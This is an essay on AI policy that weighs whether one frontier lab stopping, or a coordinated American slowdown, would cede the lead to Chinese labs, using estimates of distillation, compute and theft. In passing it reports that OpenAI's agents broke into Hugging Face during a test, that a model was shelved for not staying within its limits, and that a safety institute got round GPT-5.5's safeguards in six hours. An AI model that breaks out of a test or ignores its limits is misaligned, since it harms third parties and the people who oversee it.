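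Sixteen months is far too long an estimate, because other labs were already close to the idea. DeepSeek had already published R1's reinforcement-learning algorithm in its work on mathematics. Google had a public reasoning model two days after the full o1. It is hard to believe that both companies started from nothing in September 2024, so the true delay was probably a few months longer than the delay in the table. The effect would be much smaller if the lab that stopped had not introduced a method that others copied.

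The people and chips a departing lab leaves behind would have the opposite effect. According to Zvi's *AI #192*, Anthropic borrowed $63 billion in October 2026 for TPUs, Google's AI chips. If Anthropic gave up frontier work, it would still owe the money, so it would probably have to sell or sublet much of that computing power. The most likely takers are companies already short of chips, including Google. Many of Anthropic's researchers could also move to rivals and take their knowledge of its methods with them.

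Anthropic could prevent part of this by keeping the chips and staff for safety research, but somebody would have to pay for them. Finding that money became harder when Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, because its new shareholders invested in a company that sells frontier models.

Weaker competition would slow the remaining labs, as GPT-4's long lead suggests. OpenAI went more than a year without releasing a model that scored higher. It set its next record with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, 40 days after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead. More recently, OpenAI answered Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 after 23 days, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026.

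These dates are weak evidence about how fast the labs develop models. Training a flagship model takes longer than 23 days, so OpenAI must have had GPT-5.2 nearly ready. Competition certainly affects when a company releases the models it has. Whether it also makes the company train better models sooner depends on the company's spending and risk-taking over several years, which can't be inferred from release dates.

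A change of pace could still matter more than the delays in the table, because its effect grows over time. A three-month delay stays at three months if everyone then continues at the old speed. But if losing one competitor made the others 10% slower, the frontier would slip by more than a month for every year of progress, and by more than three months after about two and a half years. The reverse would happen if Anthropic's chips and staff made its rivals faster. Nobody has measured either effect, so even the direction of the long-run result is uncertain.

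### The pauses of 2026

Several companies held back some of their work in 2026, which is the nearest thing to an experiment. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported at the end of the month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. (An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks.)

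No other lab took the lead in August. The best new models that month in Epoch's data were Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 157.1, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, at 156.4, both at least five points below Fable 5. By 9 September, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and the two labs were level at the top.

OpenAI paused again in late September, stopping most training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

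By 29 October, Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Zvi reported was first on a new version of the Artificial Analysis index, though the public could not yet use it. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 that month. OpenAI was back with GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, less than eight weeks after the news that it had shelved the earlier model. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that Astra matched Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 on the ECI and was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index.

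Such short pauses can show very little about a lab's permanent exit. Rivals had spent months developing the models they released in those weeks, so those releases could not have been a response. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their staff, chips and customers throughout, and everyone expected them to return. The August pauses also overlapped, so they do not show the effect of one lab stopping. Google's announcement in October is at most mild evidence that a rival will not stop just because the company ahead of it has a safety problem.

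Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities is a better test of what one lab can achieve by restraint. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), GPT-5.5 was only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. DeepSeek released V4 the next day but estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, so it was OpenAI's release that made Anthropic's restraint less useful.

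To make the release safe, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse dangerous requests and gave vetted users fuller access. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way round these safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The public therefore got a model similar to Anthropic's about two weeks later, and nobody outside OpenAI could confirm how strong its protections were. Anthropic's restraint still gave defenders those two weeks, and it kept one of the two most capable hacking models away from the public for longer.

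### What open-weight models change

DeepSeek has a larger effect on safeguards than on timing. When a company runs a closed model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, it can monitor requests, ban users and fix weaknesses it discovers after release. DeepSeek has no such control over downloaded copies of R1. Users can retrain them to stop refusing requests, and DeepSeek cannot take them back.

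A careful lab's safeguards therefore matter most until an equally capable open-weight model appears. On Epoch AI's scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Kimi K3 passed Opus 4.6 after 5.3 months. Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores may overstate open-weight models' abilities, so the real interval is probably longer, especially for hacking.

Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that even a seven-month American lead gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before dangerous capabilities spread, especially since Chinese labs have lax safety standards and tend to release their models' weights. This is a good argument against losing the whole American lead, but it hardly applies to one lab stopping, because another American company would normally still be ahead of China and could give defenders early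 access to its models.

Open-weight models also make a lab's safety research easier to replace if the lab stops building. If Anthropic stopped training frontier models but kept its safety team, the team could study open models several months behind the frontier, but it would lose the chance to find problems that appear only in the newest systems before anyone deploys those systems.

### Would Chinese labs miss Claude?

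If Anthropic stopped, Chinese labs might slow down slightly. They have used Claude for distillation on a large scale, and they would have no new versions to learn from. They would still have the data they had already collected, but it would become less useful as other models improved.

Chinese labs would also turn to other teacher models, as Z.ai did when Fable 5's safeguards stopped it. Zvi reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fixed a flaw that allowed massive fraudulent distillation through its service. As long as OpenAI or Google sells a model about as good as Claude, Chinese labs would probably lose only a small part of what distillation gives them. They would lose more in programming if Claude is the better teacher there, but no public experiment compares it with the alternatives.

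This effect weakens the claim that China would take Anthropic's place, because Chinese labs would have lost one of the models they were following. Anthropic could get much the same benefit without closing by keeping its strongest models off the market, but it would then lose most of the revenue that pays for them.

### What a careful lab would take with it

Anthropic's customers would move to other companies' models and depend on those companies' safeguards, which varied widely in quality among American labs in July 2026. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that Meta's safety evaluation of its new model, Muse Spark 1.1, came close to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In the same three days, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5, possibly in breach of SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

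Neither SpaceXAI nor DeepSeek would have immediately replaced Anthropic at the frontier, because their models both scored about 154 on the ECI and OpenAI's best new model that month scored 161. OpenAI's standards therefore matter most to the comparison, followed by Google's. Both companies' standards are probably better than SpaceXAI's or DeepSeek's, so defending Anthropic on the assumption that a reckless Chinese lab would take its place overstates how necessary Anthropic is.

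Anthropic's influence on its rivals is harder to replace. In the clearest recent example, Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to admitting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company and can see what it is building. Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November OpenAI had announced a version of this, though Zvi described its evaluators as only "somewhat embedded". OpenAI might have done this anyway after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but Altman made his promise in direct response to Amodei, so Anthropic probably had some influence.

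Anthropic has also tried to shape legislation. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, Amodei used the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* to set out five things an AI law should include and the steps Anthropic had already taken towards them on its own. A company at the frontier can show that a rule is workable by following it first, which an advocate who builds nothing cannot do.

But other organisations can do some of this work. METR tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents without training a frontier model of its own. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has also proposed a measure for pacing AI development, based on how well its newly pre-trained models predict text, and called on other companies to publish the same figures. Anthropic's departure would remove probably the strongest source of pressure and good examples, but others would remain.

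Stopping would also give Anthropic a kind of influence it cannot have while it keeps building. A leading lab that gave up billions of dollars in revenue because it considered its next model too dangerous would be more convincing than any essay by its chief executive. But it could do this only once, and it would no longer be one of the leading companies whose behaviour it wanted to change. If the warning failed to persuade governments or rivals, frontier models would be built perhaps three months later, or no later at all, and there would be one fewer careful developer. The value of stopping alone therefore depends much more on whether others would follow than on the delay it would cause.

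## What would happen if all the leading American labs slowed down?

If the leading American labs all slowed down for six months, Chinese labs would probably close part of the gap but would not take the lead. A two-year slowdown would probably let them take it, unless the United States lengthened its lead first or China slowed down too. For a slowdown between six months and two years, the outcome would depend on how fast Chinese labs can improve with less American work to follow.

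All of this assumes that every leading American lab takes part, because Chinese labs could otherwise follow whichever one carried on.

### Two kinds of follower

The usual objection to a slowdown treats Chinese labs as independent. They improve at their own speed whatever American labs do, so every month of progress that America gives up comes straight off its lead. If both countries normally improve at the same speed, then

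time for China to draw level = American lead ÷ share of its speed that America gives up

Epoch AI measured an average American lead over China of seven months. With that lead, China would catch up in seven months if American progress stopped completely, and in fourteen if it slowed to half its pace.

Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) points to the shrinking gap and calls it "not the backdrop against which a country typically agrees to slow down". China had also just launched its own international AI organisation instead of waiting to join a Western effort. This is good evidence that Beijing would not choose to slow down, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs could keep up their speed, because they might have less to copy.

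The Economist article carried by Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier towed by American labs. The skier can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does.

The water-skier comparison is more convincing as a claim that Chinese labs could not overtake American labs than as a claim that they would slow down with them. Chinese labs that are seven months behind still have seven months of American work to learn from, so they would not slow down the moment American labs did. They would more likely keep catching up for a while, then struggle as they ran out of work to copy. Unlike a water-skier, who relies entirely on the boat, Chinese labs also do research of their own.

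### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published the most detailed attempt to choose between these models. It starts from a Chinese lag of six to seven months, which would be 13 to 14 months without drafting (the savings from trailing a leader). It concludes that America could slow down and stay ahead more easily than many people think, and could therefore regulate its labs without first reaching an agreement with China.

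In ChinaTalk's first scenario, American labs accept limits on research inputs, such as a cap on compute or on the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects them to lose some of their lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute falls back fewer steps than one might expect. Chinese labs also have too few chips to take full advantage.

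The Institute for Progress's estimates make it possible to put rough numbers on this, because they imply that each halving of American compute costs 3.25 months. The effect on the actual lead depends on whether distillation goes on saving Chinese labs 6.5 months or goes on saving them half of whatever the lead would otherwise be:

| Compute that American labs keep | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation still saves 6.5 months | Lead if distillation still halves the gap |
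|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

These are the leads after everything has adjusted. American labs would keep the models they already had, so the lead would shrink gradually. ChinaTalk's conclusion looks sound if American labs give up half their compute, and doubtful if they give up three-quarters. It also depends on how much time a compute advantage is worth. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which means each halving would shorten the lead by 3.6 to 7.2 months. At the upper end, a single halving would eliminate the lead.

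In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American labs keep building at full speed but delay releases to test each new model for longer. Suppose drafting gains China about six months, and American labs hold their models back for an extra six. Chinese labs then have roughly six months' less American work to learn from, so the true gap stays about the same and might widen. The blog post *America First*, by mtslive, makes a similar argument but describes it as speculation.

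If American labs released their models six months later and Chinese labs at first kept to their schedule, a seven-month gap between public models would shrink to one month. Many people would conclude that China had caught up, even though the best unreleased American models would still be well ahead. American labs would also lose sales, but ChinaTalk argues that the money would not necessarily go to Chinese labs.

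Delaying releases protects against misuse better than against loss of control of AI. ChinaTalk says this scenario is not pacing, because capabilities keep growing at the same speed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented the attack. A delay would make it harder for Chinese labs to learn from released models, but it wouldn't stop them from stealing a model or hearing about a new technique, which are also part of drafting.

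### A six-month slowdown, worked through

A simple example shows how much depends on the choice between the two models. It makes these assumptions:

- All the leading American labs work at half speed for a year and then return to full speed. They make six months' worth of their usual progress in that year instead of twelve.
- America starts seven months ahead, and the lead would have stayed at seven months without the slowdown.
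- Chinese labs lose a fixed share of the progress that American labs lose. This share, their dependence, is 0% for an independent follower and 100% for a fully dependent one, and it takes effect at once.
- Nobody steals a model, chip supplies don't change, and AI doesn't make AI research any faster.

The lead at the end of the year is then

lead afterwards = lead before − slowdown × (1 − dependence)

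| | Independent | Half dependent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese progress during the year | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| American lead afterwards | 1 month | 4 months | 7 months |
| Slowdown that would use up the whole lead | 7 months | 14 months | none would |

America stays ahead in every column, but barely if Chinese labs are independent. China would catch up only if America's starting lead were shorter or the slowdown longer. If the lead is actually 4.4 months, scaling01's lowest estimate for July 2026, independent Chinese labs would finish the year 1.6 months ahead.

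The next table shows how dependent Chinese labs must be, at minimum, for America to avoid falling behind.

| American lead at the start | 6-month slowdown | 12-month slowdown | 24-month slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months | 27% | 63% | 82% |
| 7 months | 0% | 42% | 71% |
| 9 months | 0% | 25% | 63% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The nine-month row adds the two months that ChinaTalk allows for unreleased American models. A longer starting lead may also be right because scaling01's forward-looking estimate was 8.6 to 11 months.

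The assumption that dependence takes effect at once is too favorable to America, because even a completely dependent follower would get closer for a time. Suppose Chinese labs always match American models exactly seven months late. At the end of the slow year, American labs would have made six months' worth of progress. The best Chinese model would equal the American one from month five, when American labs had made only 2.5 months' worth. The American lead would therefore have fallen to 3.5 months of ordinary progress, and it would not return to seven months until American labs had been back at full speed for seven months.

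### How dependent are Chinese labs?

ChinaTalk's figures measure the head start Chinese labs get from drafting, but the example needs their speed without it. So the figures don't directly support the middle column, although they seem to because drafting roughly halves the Chinese lag. If drafting puts Chinese labs about 6.5 months ahead of where they would be on their own, they can lose at most 6.5 months when there is nothing left to follow. After that, they progress as fast as their own research allows.

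If that speed is typical, a six-month slowdown could delay Chinese labs nearly as much as American ones, and America would keep almost all of its lead. A twelve-month slowdown would delay Chinese labs by at most 6.5 months, leaving America 1.5 months ahead. After a 24-month slowdown, China would lead by more than ten months. America's lead would run out after about 13.5 months of slowdown, the same length as China's lag without drafting. Judging by ChinaTalk's numbers, a slowdown of several months is reasonable, but a year is risky, and China could overtake America if the slowdown lasted long enough.

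The nearest historical test is the long period when GPT-4 was the leading model, which gave Chinese labs a target that barely moved. They still took fourteen months to pass it, by Epoch AI's rule. But they were much weaker then than they are now, and American labs had not really slowed down, because they were working on the models they released in 2024.

### Could China manage without a leader?

Graham Webster of Stanford rejects the idea that Chinese models are good only because of distillation. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* he writes that "there is real innovation going on". DeepSeek's R1-Zero is evidence for this, since it learned to reason without any worked solutions from another model. A lab that can do that would not stop advancing when it reached the frontier.

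AI Under Heaven accepts that Chinese labs have made important inventions, especially in efficiency, but argues that the labs mostly use them to build products like the American ones. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has similarly complained that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised models without developing their underlying principles. Labs with few chips also have a good reason to let another company try a new approach first, because they can see whether it works before spending money on it.

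They could no longer do that at the frontier. Beijing may not even want to lead in models. Astral Codex Ten described Beijing's strategy in November 2025 as staying one or two years behind on models and winning by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. If so, China might not rush to take the lead when American labs slowed down, but it could change its plan once the frontier was within reach.

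#### Forcing the follower to become independent

American labs are trying to end distillation, and The Economist article in Hindustan Times suggests that they may regret it. Some Chinese bosses already think that copying keeps them in second place, which was part of why ByteDance imposed its ban. AI Under Heaven compares this to the Soviet Union's attempts to copy American microchips, which, according to the historian Chris Miller, left it permanently behind. A Chinese lab that lost access to Claude might fall behind at first but later become a more dangerous competitor.

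By ChinaTalk's figures, ending distillation would not by itself change how long American labs could slow down without losing their lead. With distillation, they lead by seven months, and a slowdown would set Chinese labs back by up to 6.5 more, for a total of 13.5. Without it, the American lead would already be about 13.5 months, and a slowdown would not set Chinese labs back any further. Blocking distillation would backfire only if working independently made Chinese research faster than it would otherwise have been. That may happen over several years, but ByteDance's experience suggests that labs fall behind at first.

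#### Theft

A stolen model would do more damage during a slowdown than at other times. Normally the thief's advantage fades within months as American labs replace the model. If those labs have stopped improving their models, the stolen one stays at the frontier, and the thief can spend the whole slowdown building on it. Delaying releases would also make theft more tempting, because the most valuable models would stay inside the companies for longer. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft alongside his plan for pacing. Without that protection, the American lead could vanish suddenly, however much Chinese labs depend on American ones.

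#### Better Chinese chips

Over time, China may obtain the compute it lacks. CEPA's *America’s AI advantage depends on competition and compute* argues that export controls cannot hold indefinitely and that Beijing will probably reach advanced AI within a few years. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers have reasons to build a self-sufficient chip industry.

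This is a strong objection to an American slowdown that lasts many years. It matters much less for a slowdown of six or twelve months, because Huawei cannot replace Nvidia's chips in that time. A permanent American halt would put China ahead under almost any assumptions, and the dispute is about temporary halts.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The example assumed that AI does not speed up research, but by September 2026 Amodei thought it already did. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

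Anthropic had argued in May that this would widen the American lead. Its policy paper *2028* (2026), which presents two scenarios for competition with China, says that a country with more compute finds more algorithmic improvements, which let it do more with the same compute. The effect becomes stronger when models do much of the research themselves, because the leader has both better models and more chips to run them on.

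Suppose AI doubles the speed of a lab's research once its models pass a certain level, and American labs pass that level seven months before Chinese labs. In those seven months, the American labs make fourteen months' worth of ordinary progress, so their lead in capability doubles. Chinese labs then speed up as well, and the lead stops growing.

If American labs agree not to use AI in this way and Chinese labs don't, the result is reversed. American labs reach the same level and continue at their ordinary speed. Chinese labs get there seven months later, start working twice as fast, and catch up after another seven months. America would lose its lead fourteen months after it began to hold back, even though its labs never slowed down.

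This is a serious problem for one of Amodei's own proposals. In the second part of his essay, from November, he wants American law to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement. That law would not bind Chinese labs. The proposal would still be safe for a while if Chinese labs couldn't automate their research. According to the Economist article in Hindustan Times, researchers at Chinese labs suspect that automating research will take sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation won't have. The Chinese labs' shortage of chips would hold them back too.

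American companies could help Chinese labs overcome that obstacle by selling models that are good at AI research. In Anthropic's worse scenario for 2028, Chinese labs have nearly caught up, partly by using American models for their own research and development. AI Under Heaven raises the more extreme possibility that a Chinese lab might distil a model capable of improving itself and never need to copy again. Delaying the release of such models would therefore protect the American lead much more than delaying the release of ordinary chatbots.

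### Is there room to slow down?

David Sacks's claim that "every month counts", with America only six to nine months ahead, fits the independent model. If nothing American labs do affects China's speed, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. But losing one month would be a disaster only if the leader eventually became impossible to catch, and self-improving AI is the most likely way for that to happen. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump expressing a similar view, that "whoever wins AI wins".

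80,000 Hours replies that people who believe this should want to cut off Chinese labs' access to American chips and models. Sacks instead pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was at the White House. 80,000 Hours also cites a New York Times finding that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies at the time, though Sacks says ethics officials approved his position. His interests don't make his estimate of the lead wrong, and it is close to everyone else's. But it is hard to see why a month of lead would be too valuable to give up for safety testing and yet worth risking through chip sales.

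80,000 Hours concludes that America has more room to slow down than talk of a race suggests, because China is relying on American help to keep up, and America could withdraw that help. This is a good argument that the American lead can grow, but it doesn't show how much America could safely slow down while China still has that help.

#### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic wrote in its paper *2028* that it might be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if the government stopped chip smuggling, overseas renting and distillation. In its better scenario, American labs release models in 2028 that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also argued that a close race pressures companies to skip safety measures and makes governments reluctant to regulate, so it regards a long lead as a condition for being careful.

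The lower half of that range is plausible. The Institute for Progress puts the lead at about 13 months without distillation, assuming Chinese labs can still rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that those chips make up a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, losing a fifth would set China back by about one month and losing a third by about two, which would bring the lead to 14 or 15 months.

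The six months in ChinaTalk's title refer to a lead in compute, not in what models can do. A lead close to 24 months would require either that compute helps more than the Institute for Progress assumes or that the compute gap keeps widening.

ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will firmly enforce the November rule on rented chips. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Washington has held back from harsher measures because Beijing could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which go into missiles and drones, and because American data centres use many Chinese components.

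#### What Amodei proposes to do about China

In its May paper, Anthropic treated the lead as something to build. Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed using some of it for a joint slowdown by companies in democratic countries. He added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing partly that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

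Amodei combined his slowdown plan with demands on China policy. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei repeated his call for chip controls and asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. According to NDTV, he also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

Those aims conflict, because a slowdown uses up the lead that the controls create. Kumari writes that Amodei acknowledges this and accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. He still claims that coordinated pacing could give developers the time they need without sacrificing the lead. He hopes to gain an extra year or two. With a seven-month lead, even one year would take America close to the limit of about 13.5 months, and two years would go far beyond it.

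If the controls and the defences against distillation together produced a 15-month lead, America could slow down by a year and still be three months ahead of fully independent Chinese labs. A two-year slowdown would require either a lead at the top of Anthropic's range or China's participation. The controls therefore have to work before most of the slowing happens, but Amodei wants the slowing to start soon because he thinks AI is already speeding up.

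China's participation looks unlikely for now. Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War script, and the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's research on technology policy, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to releasing open-weight models, though she expects it would stop the releases and keep the details to itself.

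#### What counts as losing the lead

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities America's lead is supposed to cover, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Factories, energy and alliances matter too.

If he is right, America could recover from a slowdown that left China a month or two ahead for a while. The calculations above would then be too strict, because they treat any Chinese lead as a failure. But if AI research becomes largely automatic, a short lead could grow quickly, and a margin of one or two months would be too thin to risk. The case for an American slowdown is therefore strongest before AI can do most of the research, when a mistake about China's dependence would do the least harm.
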